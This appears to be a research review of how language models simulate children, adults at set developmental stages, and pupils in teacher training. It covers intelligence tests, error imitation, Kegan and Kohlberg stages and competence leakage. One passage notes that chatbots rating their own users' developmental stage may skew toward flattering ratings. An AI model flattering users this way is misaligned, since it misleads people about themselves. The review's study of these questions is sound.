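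The lower rewards alone would be weak evidence of childlike behaviour, since a persona that chose at random would also earn less. The weights are more informative because random choices would pull both of them towards zero. If the exploration weight was positive to begin with, randomness can't explain why it was higher for younger personas. The model also could not have memorised the right choices, because each game used new numbers. It may still have drawn on the idea, common in writing about children, that they are curious and like to try things.

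The same researchers had ChatGPT describe 196 kinds of car at different ages, then had an image-recognition system match photographs to the descriptions. The system was right about 4% of the time with the two-year-old's descriptions and 54.9% of the time with the 20-year-old's. This kind of failure is much easier to simulate, because any vague description, such as one about big wheels and loud noises, will lower the score. In the chocolate task, the child fails only by saying "the drawer", so a vague answer doesn't count as a failure.

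### Newer models

No one appears to have repeated the false-belief experiment with models from 2025 or 2026. Shen and colleagues observe that work on simulating people mostly concerns adults and rarely deals with development. The next section covers their own study, which applies age prompts to a battery of tests. Two other studies from 2026 test whether newer models can fail on purpose, though neither has them simulate young children.

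*"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough* (2026) describes a pilot study in which six models played fifth-grade readers. Real pupils answered 69% of the questions correctly on average, while the models answered 96% to 99% correctly. The three newest models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, scored highest. The pilot also measured how far each set of results was from the real pupils' distribution, with 0 meaning identical. Random guessing scored 0.52, which was closer to the pupils than any of the six models, which scored between 0.63 and 0.77.

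The other study concerns adults, but like the chocolate task it looks for a particular wrong answer. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues, 2026) used questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as how much dirt there is in a hole 3 feet deep, wide and long. Many people multiply and say 27 cubic feet, but a hole contains no dirt. Each persona had a stated level of reflection, from 0 to 4, and a less reflective persona should give the tempting answer more often. The researchers compared 471 personas per run with 473 adults on an established test and a new one. People's answers to the new test were not public when the models' training data ended, so the models could not have learned how people usually do on it.

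| Share of tempting wrong answers | Established test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| People | 33% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 18% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 10% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered every question correctly in four separate runs, whatever the persona's level. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the tempting answer about as often as people on the established test, where the human figure is an estimate for people who had not seen the questions before. On both tests, the questions on which it gave the tempting answer most and least often were the same as for people. In a smaller trial with 150 personas, Claude Fable 5 came closest to the human rates among the additional models tested. So a very capable model can produce specific human errors on request, even on new questions, but others barely do, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which gave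 one tempting answer in 2,400.

Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro made most of these errors only when they could reason before answering. This fits the two-year-old's "Cupboard!", where the explanation came after the answer. A model that first works out what the persona would get wrong is more likely to write the wrong answer. But reasoning first doesn't work for every model, since GPT-5.6 Sol made almost no errors at either of the two reasoning settings tested.

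A model can also match the human average with personas that are individually unrealistic. Only 20% of Claude Sonnet 5's personas got two or three of the four established questions right, compared with 73% of people. Most of its other personas got nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong. People's scores on the two tests had a correlation of only 0.36, compared with 0.88 to 0.97 for the three models that made errors. Weatherhead and colleagues suggest that the models apply the stated level as a general answering pattern instead of varying its effect from question to question. A child persona that worked this way would pass or fail every task, whereas a real four-year-old might get the chocolate question right and the pencils question wrong.

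## Does a stated age change performance across a whole intelligence test?

A single task can't show much about whether a persona performs at its assigned level. Intelligence tests for children combine many short tasks and have norms for each age. Researchers can therefore assign a persona an age, run the whole test and compare each ability with the norm for that age.

Shen and colleagues tested this in May 2026 with a benchmark called ChildAgentEval. They call the goal cognitive age alignment, meaning that an AI system's behaviour matches a given stage of human cognitive development. By their definition, a younger persona's language, memory and reasoning should each have the limits usual for its age, and its errors should be typical of that age. Scoring lower on everything isn't enough.

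### Ten tasks in a web browser

The tasks follow the fourth edition of the Wechsler scale, which is for ages 6 to 16, but use new items because the clinical ones are protected. They cover four abilities:

- verbal knowledge: saying what two things have in common (Similarities), defining words (Vocabulary) and answering questions about everyday social rules (Comprehension);
- visual reasoning: copying a pattern with blocks (Block Design), choosing pictures that belong together (Picture Concepts) and completing a pattern (Matrix Reasoning);
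- working memory: repeating digits (Digit Span) and sorting a mixture of letters and numbers (Letter-Number Sequencing);
- processing speed: matching symbols to a key (Coding) and searching for a symbol (Symbol Search), both against the clock.

The model receives screenshots of the pages and a list of the buttons and text boxes, and answers by clicking or typing. As in the clinical test, older personas start at harder items, and a task ends after a set number of failures in a row. Two people scored each open-ended answer without knowing which model gave it or the target age.

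Shen and colleagues tested six models at ages 7, 10, 13 and 16. Four were commercial, and two were open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model took the test twice at each age, once with a plain prompt stating the age and once with a detailed "skill card".

With the plain prompt, GPT-5.4 earned 0.53 of the available points as a seven-year-old, 0.49 at ten, 0.46 at thirteen and 0.52 at sixteen. It scored higher on Vocabulary as a seven-year-old (0.93) than as a sixteen-year-old (0.78). None of the other models improved steadily with age. Shen and colleagues conclude that changing the stated age does not meaningfully restrict a model's reasoning. But they did not test the models without a stated age, so the plain prompt may have lowered scores somewhat at every age.

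### How the skill cards work

To make the cards, Shen and colleagues collected speech and writing by young people aged 6 to 17 and removed everything adults had said. The material for younger children was mostly speech, including the CHILDES corpus and recordings of children narrating a picture book about a frog. The material for older ones included school projects and classroom discussions. The researchers divided all of it into four age bands: 6–8, 9–11, 12–14 and 15–17.

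Software then measured features such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary and how often the children used words like "because" or corrected themselves mid-sentence. GPT-5.4 received these statistics with samples of the texts and wrote a card for each band. Each card limits vocabulary and the number of reasoning steps, and lists the strategies and errors to expect.

Five filters apply the card. The first keeps younger personas from using academic words and complicated sentences. The second limits what the persona remembers from page to page, or adds errors to it. The third restricts younger personas to matching what they can see, while older ones may form a hypothesis and check it. The fourth makes younger personas easier to mislead with differences in height or area, and the fifth has them explain social rules only from their own point of view.

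The data support some of these limits better than others. Recordings can show how long a seven-year-old's sentences are, but not how many digits the child can remember or how well they copy a block pattern. Shen and colleagues mention summaries of developmental research but don't name them, and GPT-5.4 may have filled gaps with information about children from its training data. The study did not test the cards and the filters separately, so it is unclear which changed the scores.

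The table gives each model's total as a share of the available points. For the cards, the four ages stand for the four bands.

| Model | Plain prompt, ages 7 / 10 / 13 / 16 | Skill cards, ages 7 / 10 / 13 / 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.53 / 0.49 / 0.46 / 0.52 | 0.41 / 0.42 / 0.49 / 0.50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37 / 0.48 / 0.44 / 0.39 | 0.32 / 0.38 / 0.45 / 0.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.46 / 0.47 / 0.46 / 0.44 | 0.36 / 0.45 / 0.47 / 0.48 |
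| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.31 / 0.31 / 0.28 / 0.31 | 0.25 / 0.25 / 0.33 / 0.37 |
| Qwen3.5-27B (open-weight) | 0.32 / 0.34 / 0.29 / 0.30 | 0.23 / 0.23 / 0.24 / 0.28 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) | 0.28 / 0.29 / 0.27 / 0.25 | 0.23 / 0.25 / 0.27 / 0.27 |

Shen and colleagues report that scores rise steadily with age for the four commercial models when the cards are used, but show no clear age order for the two open-weight ones. With the cards, though, the open-weight models' totals also never fall from one age to the next. The two groups differ in the size of the gain between the youngest and oldest ages, which is 0.04 and 0.05 for the open-weight models and 0.09 to 0.13 for the commercial ones. Both open-weight models scored 0.10 or less on Vocabulary at every age, even with the plain prompt, so the cards could hardly lower their scores there.

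### Comparing the personas with real children

The norm tables turn points into a score relative to children of the same age. The average child scores 100 at every age, and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely children differ, is 15. Shen and colleagues report each result as a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below average:

z = (*S* − 100) / 15, so *S* = 100 + 15z

GPT-5.4's "seven-year-old" has a working-memory z-score of 5.33. Its score is therefore 100 + 15 × 5.33, or about 180.

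Practically no real child scores this high. *Extended Norms* (Raiford, Courville and colleagues, 2019) estimates that one child in 20 million has a full-scale IQ of 180 or more. It also reports that the best working-memory score among 108 highly gifted children on the next edition of the test was 162. GPT-5.4 reached 180 by repeating every sequence of digits correctly. *Deficits in Auditory Rhythm Perception in Children With Auditory Processing Disorder* (Sidiras, Iliadou and colleagues, 2019) reports that primary school children usually get no more than 15 of the 30 sequences right on a Greek version of Digit Span.

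With the cards, GPT-5.4 still got full marks on Digit Span at all four ages. Shen and colleagues suggest that a model's memory depends on its context window, the text it can consult at one time, and that instructions can hardly limit it. But with similar cards, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.47, 0.58 and 0.63 at the three younger ages and 1.00 at the oldest, and Qwen3.5-27B showed a similar rise. Gemma 4 31B failed to recall digits only when playing a ten-year-old. So the limit can work, at least roughly, but GPT-5.4 seems not to have applied it. GPT-5.4 could not have repeated the digits if the filter had removed them from the text available to it.

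Here are GPT-5.4's scores converted to the scale on which every age group averages 100.

| Persona | Verbal knowledge | Working memory | Visual reasoning | Processing speed | Full-scale IQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age 7, plain prompt | 180 | 180 | 70 | 79 | 131 |
| Age 16, plain prompt | 137 | 167 | 52 | 68 | 103 |
| Age 7, skill card | 158 | 180 | 68 | 71 | 121 |
| Age 10, skill card | 142 | 180 | 58 | 59 | 106 |
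| Age 13, skill card | 144 | 171 | 56 | 62 | 105 |
| Age 16, skill card | 139 | 167 | 52 | 52 | 101 |

If a model simulated average children of different ages well, its points would rise with age and its scores on this scale would stay near 100. Real digit-span results follow this pattern. In *Intrinsic brain indices of verbal working memory capacity in children and adolescents*, the raw scores of 68 young people rose with age (a correlation of 0.43), while their age-adjusted scores showed no significant trend. With the cards, GPT-5.4's full-scale IQ instead falls from an above-average 121 at age 7 to about average, 101, at age 16. This is because its points rise by only 0.09, and real children improve far more between those ages.

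Of the 16 card runs by commercial models, 11 produced a full-scale IQ above 100, and all four below 100 came from Qwen3.6-Plus. Across the four ages, Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed closest overall to the average child's 100, scoring 107, 101, 109 and 102. These totals alone make the simulation look better than it is, because the 102 at age sixteen combines 167 for working memory and 122 for verbal knowledge with 76 for visual reasoning and 45 for processing speed.

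Real people also have uneven profiles, but the gaps are much smaller. *Rates of Apparently Abnormal WAIS-4 Patterns in the Normal Population* reports that, on the adult version of the test, 16% of people have a gap of at least 25 points between two of the main abilities. When GPT-5.4 plays a seven-year-old with the card, the gap is 112 points.

These conversions are approximate. The norms for Pearson's *Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children* (2003) come from 2,200 children who took the clinical test, and Shen and colleagues did not give their web version to any children. If their tasks are easier or harder than the originals, the converted scores will be too high or too low. That error could mean a full-scale IQ of 106 is actually below average, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 112 points.

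### Low scores that are not part of the role

The persona probably has little to do with GPT-5.4's visual scores, which are low enough to suggest a child with serious difficulties. With the plain prompt, it scored 0.09 on Block Design as a seven-year-old and 0.15 as a sixteen-year-old. If playing a young child had lowered its score, it should have done much better at sixteen. No model scored above 0.15 on Block Design at any age, with or without a card.

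Models show much the same strengths and weaknesses as in ChildAgentEval when they aren't asked to play a child. In *LEVANTE-bench*, Tan, Cardinal and colleagues (2026) tested 22 models without a persona, most of them not in ChildAgentEval, on six tasks and compared them with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12. The models did relatively well on vocabulary, sentence understanding and mathematics. All of them were close to chance on mental rotation (recognising a shape that has been turned), and even the commercial models struggled with matrix reasoning.

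The processing-speed scores are even harder to interpret. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that these scores partly reflect how long the model's servers and the browser software take to respond. A persona may therefore complete few items in the time allowed because of a slow connection.

A fixed weakness can also look like good role-play at one age. With the cards, Gemini 3.1 Pro's visual reasoning score is 106 at seven, close to a real child's, but 76 at sixteen. Its performance barely changed between the two ages (0.82 and 0.86 on Picture Concepts, 0.09 both times on Block Design), so the match at seven is a coincidence. A persona can hide abilities but not add them, so better cards would not give this model the visual reasoning of an average sixteen-year-old.

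### How solid is the age order?

GPT-5.4's totals with the cards rise at every step, so the rank correlation between age and score is 1.00. This is weak evidence with only four ages, because four different scores in random order have a 1 in 24 chance of rising at every step. The results from all six models are more convincing. With the cards, no model's total fell from one age to the next, while without them every model's total fell at least once. But these aren't six independent tests, because all the models used the same set of cards.

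Shen and colleagues ran each combination once, with the model always choosing the most probable next word. Repeating a run should give nearly the same result, so repeats wouldn't measure how much the scores would change if the prompt were reworded slightly. They call their figures descriptive and give no margins of error.

With the cards, Gemini 3.1 Pro's Comprehension score rises from 0.10 at age ten to 0.81 at age thirteen. A task ends after several failures in a row, so a few bad answers near the start may have ended it early for the ten-year-old. If the ten tasks counted equally, the rise in Comprehension alone would add 0.07 to the total, as much as the total actually rose between those ages.

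The test itself may also put older personas at a disadvantage. With the plain prompt, all six totals dropped between ages 10 and 13. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had identical Comprehension scores at every age (1.00, 0.90, 0.81 and 0.81). It would be odd for two companies' models to get worse in exactly the same way, so a more likely explanation is that starting at later items somehow lowers older personas' scores. If so, the plain prompt may have had slightly more effect than the flat totals suggest.

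Even if scores rose reliably with the stated age, that would not show that the models simulate development. The cards allow more vocabulary, memory and reasoning at each successive age, so a model that follows them should score higher at each age. Shen and colleagues argue that the models are not failing at random, because their language becomes simpler as their scores fall. GPT-5.4 scores 0.09 at age seven and 0.38 at age sixteen on a combined measure of language complexity. But the cards limit language directly, so it would become simpler whatever caused the lower scores.

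### Why a weaker model is not a younger one

With the plain prompt, GPT-5.4's seven-year-old persona scores 180, 180, 70 and 79. To resemble an average seven-year-old, it would need to lose 80 points in working memory and gain 30 in visual reasoning. Lowering every score by 30 points would give 150, 150, 40 and 49. Their average of about 97 is close to an ordinary child's 100, but the persona would still have an exceptional memory for digits and be unable to copy a simple pattern.

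The same problem arises within a single task. In the reading study *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, models scored far above real pupils. As a simple fix, the researchers changed randomly chosen correct answers to wrong ones until the models' average matched the pupils'. They then checked whether the same questions were hard for pupils and models, using a rank correlation where 1 means exactly the same order of difficulty. The correlation between two separate groups of real pupils was 0.85. For the two models with random errors, the correlation with pupils was only 0.07 and 0.09, because the models were as likely to miss an easy question as a hard one.

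The researchers also told the models to act as below-average readers who get about two in three questions right, with realistic mistakes on the harder ones. One of the two models still answered almost everything correctly.

There is, however, some evidence that less capable models behave a little like younger children on some tasks. Tan and colleagues found that in mathematics, sentence understanding and questions about what other people think and feel, the smallest models' answers, including their wrong ones, resembled those of less able children, who were often younger. Larger models' answers were closer to those of more able children. This did not hold for vocabulary or matrix reasoning, and the questions that were easy for models often differed from those that were easy for children. In mathematics, children did worst on multiplication and fractions, while models did worst on counting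 objects in a picture.

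## Can a model write as an adult at a chosen stage?

A model playing a seven-year-old has to fail at things it can do, such as repeating long strings of digits. Playing an adult at a given stage mostly doesn't require this. Someone at Kegan's stage 3 can be an excellent accountant, so the model can still use its knowledge and change only how the character makes sense of things.

### What a person can step back from

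At stage 3, a person can't yet step back from other people's expectations. They can notice that two friends want different things from them, but have no independent standard for deciding between the two. Kegan describes the next step as bringing such expectations to an "internal court of judgment" in an interview on the website of Minds at Work, a firm that applies his theory. According to UTHSC's *Self-Authorship Theory*, a teaching page from an American medical university, each way of knowing becomes part of a more complex one, so a person at stage 4 still cares about approval.

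Suppose two people have to complete the sentence "If I am asked to compromise...". These endings are invented illustrations:

- Stage 3: "...I usually go along with it. I'd hate the others to think I'm difficult."
- Stage 4: "...I ask myself whether it touches something I really care about. If it does, I'll say no, and they may be annoyed with me for a while."

The choice doesn't reveal the stage. Someone at stage 3 might refuse to compromise because their family would be ashamed of them, and someone at stage 4 might agree after deciding that the friendship matters more. Phrases like "my values" are also poor evidence, since a person may have taken those values from their church or profession without questioning them. A model could easily copy such phrases without reproducing the stage's reasoning.

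### Twenty unfinished sentences

The sentence about compromise comes from the Developmental Sentence Completion Test, which Xiao and colleagues introduced in May 2026. Its 20 sentences cover ten situations from Kegan's standard interview, such as success, loss and feeling torn. Each situation appears once in the first person and once about someone else, because some people give a socially desirable answer about themselves and reveal more when describing someone else.

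For the simulation, the researchers took 23 descriptions of people from the literature on adult development, including a perfectionist leader and a college student. Twelve had a full stage as their target, and eleven had an in-between stage, such as 3/4. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the test six times for each profile, producing 138 sets of answers. The researchers instructed it to reflect the person's developmental stage and limitations, and to use mostly plain language.

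Twelve models then tried to identify the stage from the answers alone. Three (Grok 4.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) got all 138 right. Five others made mistakes only on the in-between stages, and Mistral 3 Large did worst, with 49% correct overall.

Two people with a basic grounding in the theory also read 46 of the sets, two per profile, without knowing the intended stages. Their combined label matched the intended stage exactly in 65.2% of cases and was never more than half a stage away. Exact matches were much more common for full stages (91%) than for in-between ones (39%). Most errors were too high, with 28.3% of labels above the intended stage and 6.5% below.

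This is fairly good evidence that a model can write below its default on a questionnaire. Gemini 3.1 Pro's own answers, without a persona, were rated stage 4. Because the readers were never more than half a stage off, they must have placed every stage 3 persona at 3/4 or lower. There is less evidence for the lower stages, with only one profile at stage 2 and one at 2/3.

### Did the text overshoot, or did the readers?

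The upward errors are more striking than they look from the percentages, because Xiao and colleagues used the lower rating when the two readers disagreed. A label could therefore be too high only if both readers' ratings were too high, which happened in 13 of the 46 cases.

Gemini 3.1 Pro may have made some personas too mature, so that a persona meant to be at 3/4 read as a 4 because the writing slid towards the model's default. Alternatively, the readers may have rated the answers too generously. Some evidence comes from 83 real adults who took the same test. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three people with the same grounding in the theory rated their answers. Both models had recovered every intended stage on the simulated answers, so the differences between human and model ratings can be compared directly across the simulated and real answers.

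| | Simulated people | Real people |
|---|---|---|
| Human label same as the model's | 65% | 46% |
| Within half a stage | 100% | 83% |
| Human label higher | 28% | 38% |
| Human label lower | 7% | 16% |

Human readers rated answers higher than the models did more often than they rated them lower, even when real people had written the answers. This suggests that the readers were generous or the models were strict, because a simulator writing above its assigned stage can't explain a difference in ratings of answers it didn't write. The simulator may also have overshot to some extent. Nobody had interviewed the 83 adults to establish their stages, so we can't tell which raters were more accurate.

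Breaking the readers' errors down by stage would help show whether the writing slides towards stage 4 or the readers are generous. If the writing slides, readers should score personas meant to be at 2/3 or 3/4 too high and those at 4/5 too low, whereas generous readers would score all of them too high. A stronger test would have the same readers score a mix of simulated answers and answers from people whose stage a certified interviewer had already determined.

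The three perfect scores don't settle whether the writing is realistic either. Gemini 3.1 Pro was both the writer and one of the raters, and the other models probably learned about Kegan's stages from much the same books and articles. If the writer includes the signs of stage 3 described there, a rater looking for the same signs will find them, whether or not real people at stage 3 write that way. These models also never confused 3/4 with 3 or 4, which is suspicious because trained human readers got most of the in-between cases wrong.

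### Real people are less consistent

The human readers said the simulated answers were unusually consistent. To check this, Xiao and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro rate each completed sentence separately. It rated almost all of a stage 4 persona's sentences at stage 4, while its ratings of real people's sentences varied much more.

The sentence "When both choices feel right..." was by far the most useful for predicting a real person's overall label. "A team celebrates a project that succeeded. The person who led it..." was less reliable, because some people at stage 3 gave completions that resembled stage 4. The simulated adults showed little of this unevenness. The personas in Weatherhead and colleagues' reflection tests had a similar fault. Most got nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong.

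Human readers also agreed with each other more about simulated people than about real ones. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the two readers of the simulated answers reached 0.93, while pairs of readers of the real answers ranged from 0.49 to 0.81. Part of the gap arises because the simulated adults ranged from stage 2 to stage 5, and this kind of measure rises when the cases are more spread out. Most of the real adults were between stages 3 and 4, and none received a consensus label of 2 or 5. The real adults came from professional and academic networks and most used chatbots every day, so they don't represent adults in general.

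### What models write when nobody assigns a stage

Xiao and colleagues also gave the test to 29 models without a persona. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated all the answers, and no human checked its ratings.

| Rating | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| 3 | 3 | Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma 3 |
| 3/4 | 6 | Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 Mini |
| 4 | 15 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 |
| 4/5 | 3 | GPT-5.5, Mistral Medium 3.1 |
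| 5 | 1 | Claude Opus 4.6 |

Most of the frontier models of spring 2026 were rated at stage 4 or 4/5, and newer models generally received higher ratings than older ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rating shows how much answer length may matter. It completed the sentences with single words such as "Disappointed" and "Negotiate", which the instructions explicitly allowed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro took this as a sign of stage 2. The guide for human readers called for less confidence about answers this short. If older models wrote less, length would explain part of the rise in ratings over time.

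Xiao and colleagues' ratings describe what models write by default, and the researchers don't claim that the models themselves have reached a developmental stage. A persona at stage 3 has to depart from that default. The Kegan study offers no direct evidence on whether such a persona drifts back toward the default as a conversation goes on, because its simulated adults only filled in questionnaires. Nobody argued with them or asked them to explain an answer, as an interviewer would.

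### Stages read from chat histories

The one result from conversation concerns real people, who asked the chatbot they normally used to judge their stage from their past chats. For the 69 people with complete data, the chatbots' ratings averaged 4.15, while ratings of the same people's questionnaires averaged 3.67 from human readers and 3.53 from a model. The chatbot's rating was at least a full stage away from the human label in about 41% of cases.

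Xiao and colleagues attribute most of the upward skew to conversation itself. People may well sound more independent when instructing a chatbot than when completing sentences about broken promises. But the rater also changed. One model had rated everyone's questionnaires in the same way, whereas each chatbot rated its own user and may have been biased toward flattering ratings. The chat history presumably also included the chatbot's replies, which were probably written at about stage 4. Measuring a persona's stage from a dialogue would raise the same problems, because the rating could rise even if the persona didn't change.

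### Kohlberg's moral stages

Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral reasoning is also about how people justify a choice. In his best-known dilemma, Heinz has to decide whether to steal a drug from an inventor to save his dying wife. The reasons in the table are invented examples.

| Level | Stage | What matters most | A possible reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preconventional | 1 | Avoiding punishment | "He shouldn't, because he'd go to prison." |
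| Preconventional | 2 | Own interests, fair exchange | "He should, because he needs her and can pay the man back later." |
| Conventional | 3 | Approval, good relationships | "He should, because a good husband wouldn't let her die." |
| Conventional | 4 | Law and social order | "He shouldn't, because people can't just ignore the law when it's hard on them." |
| Postconventional | 5 | Rights and fair agreements | "He should, because her right to live outweighs a property law." |
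| Postconventional | 6 | Universal principles | "He should, and he'd owe a stranger the same." |

Kohlberg's theory of moral development is contested. *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test* (Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) summarises the main objections, which are that the theory favours individualistic cultures, has a gender bias, and neglects intuition and emotion.

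The test they used doesn't require anyone to write a justification. After reading a dilemma, the respondent sees 12 considerations and ranks the four most important. The score is

*P* = 10 × (4*s*₁ + 3*s*₂ + 2*s*₃ + *s*₄)

where each *s* is 1 if the consideration in that position belongs to stage 5 or 6, and 0 otherwise. If only the first and third choices are postconventional, *P* is 10 × (4 + 2) = 60. Average adults score between 40 and 46, and graduate students between 53 and 63.

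Random answers would have scored about 31 on the nine dilemmas that Tanmay and colleagues used. GPT-3 scored 30, often picking statements 1, 3, 5 and 7 regardless of their content, while GPT-4 scored 56. In August 2025, Han and Chua gave a newer version of the test to two Claude models and two ChatGPT models, and all four scored between 58 and 64 (*Unveiling moral development in generative AI chatbots*, 2026). So in a couple of years, models' scores without a persona rose from chance to the level of a graduate student.

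Models also reason at a high stage when they have to write the justification themselves. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) collected more than 600 answers to six dilemmas from 13 models. Other language models scored the answers and placed 86% of them at stages 5 and 6. The figure for people is about 20%, and they are most often at stage 4. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that the language models doing the scoring may respond to high-minded wording. They also found that some models gave reasons typical of stage 5 or 6 for choices that fitted stage 3 or 4 better. A persona could likewise give reasons typical of its assigned stage but make choices that fit another.

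A model's default moral stage is a worse starting point for role-playing a typical adult than its default Kegan stage. Kegan's stage 4 was the most common label among the 83 real adults, so a model that ignored its assigned stage might still pass for one of them. But a model that discusses the Heinz dilemma in terms of universal rights would sound unlike most people.

### Asking for a moral stage

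Kasat and colleagues conclude that postconventional reasoning is "baked in, not prompted out", but their prompts don't really test this. They asked models to answer directly, to reason step by step, or to answer as a moral philosopher, who would probably reason at stage 5 or 6 anyway. The researchers never asked the models to answer as someone who cares mainly about staying out of prison or pleasing the neighbours.

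An ordinary professional role is a slightly better test. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EMNLP*, told 14 models to play a teacher and gave them 88 dilemmas from school life, such as whether to keep a pupil's secret when the rules require reporting it. Nine human experts assigned each answer to one of Kohlberg's three levels, scored from 1 to 3. In English, five models averaged about 2.0, the conventional level, and the other nine averaged between 2.5 and 2.8. In Chinese, all 14 averaged between 2.5 and 2.9. DeepSeek-V3, given the same role in both languages, averaged 2.00 in English and 2.93 in Chinese, a difference of almost a whole level.

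These results suggest that the default is more fixed in some models than in others, but there are reasons for caution. One version of Qwen3-235B has identical scores in English and Chinese for all five categories of dilemma, which looks more like a copying error than a coincidence. The prompt also did not specify a moral level, so neither 2.0 nor 2.9 counts as a failure to follow it. The scores can be used to compare models with each other, but they don't show which model reasoned most like a real teacher.

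In the experiment closest to the question, Kim, Hong and Kim (2026, *Do Morals Guide How LLMs Think?*) wrote prompts for different moral stages based on Kohlberg's theory. They used the Defining Issues Test, the ranking test described above, to verify that the models' responses matched the stages. They then gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. Prompts for more advanced stages tended to produce more reflective problem-solving, which often accompanied better performance.

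The check supports the idea that a prompt can shift a model's moral stage, at least when the model only has to rank ready-made considerations. Ranking is easier than reasoning, because a model that has learned which considerations belong to which stage could choose the right ones without being able to argue from them. The effect on MMLU is a problem for anyone who wants to change one trait at a time. Moral stage shouldn't affect whether a simulated adult knows chemistry, but the prompt for a lower stage may also make the persona a less careful problem-solver.

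Safety training may also make the lowest adult stages difficult to play. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tested how well models play characters ranging from morally good to villainous. Models did steadily worse as the characters became less moral, with the largest drop at the step to self-serving characters. The traits they portrayed worst included "deceitful" and "manipulative", which conflict with the aims of safety training.

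Self-interest is also central to stage 2 in both Kegan's and Kohlberg's theories, so a model might soften a stage 2 persona for the same reason. The comparison is limited, because a low stage isn't the same as bad character. A person at stage 2 may keep every bargain they make, and a villain can defend his actions with sophisticated reasoning. A model that avoids selfish characters might therefore play a scheming philosopher badly and an honest stage 2 trader quite well.

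## Does a simulated learner exceed its assigned level in conversation?

Most tests of simulated children and adults score answers to separate questions. Staying at the assigned level is harder for a simulated pupil in teacher training, because the teacher asks it to explain its answers, offers hints and sets new problems. In November 2026, Xu and colleagues published the most direct evidence on whether the assigned level lasts through such a conversation. They examined 130 conversations between teachers and simulated pupils, containing 3,339 pupil replies.

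The conversations cover three exercises from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), each featuring a different student. Raphael is the third-grader who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger, Cecilia is a first-grader learning to add, and Caleb is a fifth-grader trying to identify a white powder. GPT-4o played Cecilia, and GPT-5.3-chat played Raphael and Caleb.

### Two kinds of leakage

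In her profile, Cecilia works out 6 + 2 by drawing six circles and then two more, and counting on from the first number: "6, 7, 8." She doesn't know that 2 + 6 gives the same answer. She always starts from the number the teacher mentions first, so she should solve 2 + 6 by starting at 2 and counting on six more. She never knows an answer before she has counted, and if the total would be more than 20, she says, "That is too many." But she can subtract by crossing out circles, and she understands words such as "altogether" and "equal".

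A reply can break such a profile by showing too much competence or too little. Xu and colleagues divide excess competence, or competence leakage, into two kinds. In knowledge leakage, the pupil uses knowledge or a method that the profile rules out. In metacognition leakage, the pupil shows awareness of its own mistakes, or learns something, when according to the profile it shouldn't.

In an example of knowledge leakage, a teacher asks Raphael how many apples he would have left if the teacher took 30 from 325. He correctly says 295, but by his own method he should say 315, because he would take 2 from 3 in the tens column. In an example of metacognition leakage, a teacher offers him a hint and he replies that he thinks he went wrong by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger each time, even though he is supposed to believe that his method is fine.

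Leakage doesn't always produce a better answer. Caleb is right from the start that the powder is baking soda, but he doesn't realise that some tests are more informative than others, so he compares all five properties, from texture to how the powder mixes with water, before he decides. If he remarked that fizzing in vinegar already ruled out most of the candidates, he would be reasoning above his assigned level without changing his answer.

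### What went wrong most often

Human annotators marked the replies that broke a profile, and four language models then sorted these violations by type. The researchers classified the 22% on which fewer than three models agreed.

| | Adding (Cecilia) | Subtraction (Raphael) | Science (Caleb) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies by the pupil | 958 | 1,768 | 613 |
| Violations | 181 | 251 | 56 |
| Share with knowledge leakage | 36.5% | 66.9% | 55.4% |
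| Share with metacognition leakage | 7.7% | 12.4% | 10.7% |

A single reply can show both kinds of leakage, so the shares may overlap. Together they cover between 67% and 79% of Raphael's violations and between 55% and 66% of Caleb's, but at most 44% of Cecilia's. In her other violations, Cecilia either failed to show something her profile says she knows or broke the profile in a way that fitted none of the categories. Xu and colleagues call over-competence the predominant problem in all three exercises, but for Cecilia this can only mean that it was more common than either of the other two types.

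An example from the leftover category suggests that the profile can cause mistakes. Raphael's profile has him say things like "I prefer to do it my way" when a teacher tries to teach him borrowing. But he also answers "I like to solve it my way" when a teacher only asks if he is ready to take another look at his work, where a simple yes would have fitted.

Metacognition leakage was the rarer kind in every exercise, but models may not be better at avoiding it. Xu and colleagues did not control the teachers' questions, and the teachers may have asked few that would prompt it.

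Raphael's replies averaged 5.2 words, compared with 11.7 for the teachers. Leakage can therefore occur in replies short enough for any third-grader, such as "295 apples", and doesn't depend on the long, complex speech that Liu and Fourtassi found when simulated children talked freely.

### Replaying the same moments

To see whether the conversation contributed, Xu and colleagues took leaks by Raphael and Caleb and recreated the moment just before each one. They kept the pupil's profile and the teacher's last question, and varied how much of the earlier conversation the model received:

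1. **Isolated question.** The model sees only the teacher's last question. If the question makes no sense on its own, GPT-5 rewords it or adds a short lead-in.
2. **Conversation as background.** The model's instructions include the earlier conversation as a block of text, followed by the teacher's question.
3. **Conversation replayed.** The model receives the same conversation as a series of messages, as if it had written the pupil's lines itself.
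4. **Conversation regenerated.** The teacher's lines start again from the beginning, and the model writes all of the pupil's replies. GPT-5 adjusts the teacher's lines where they no longer fit.

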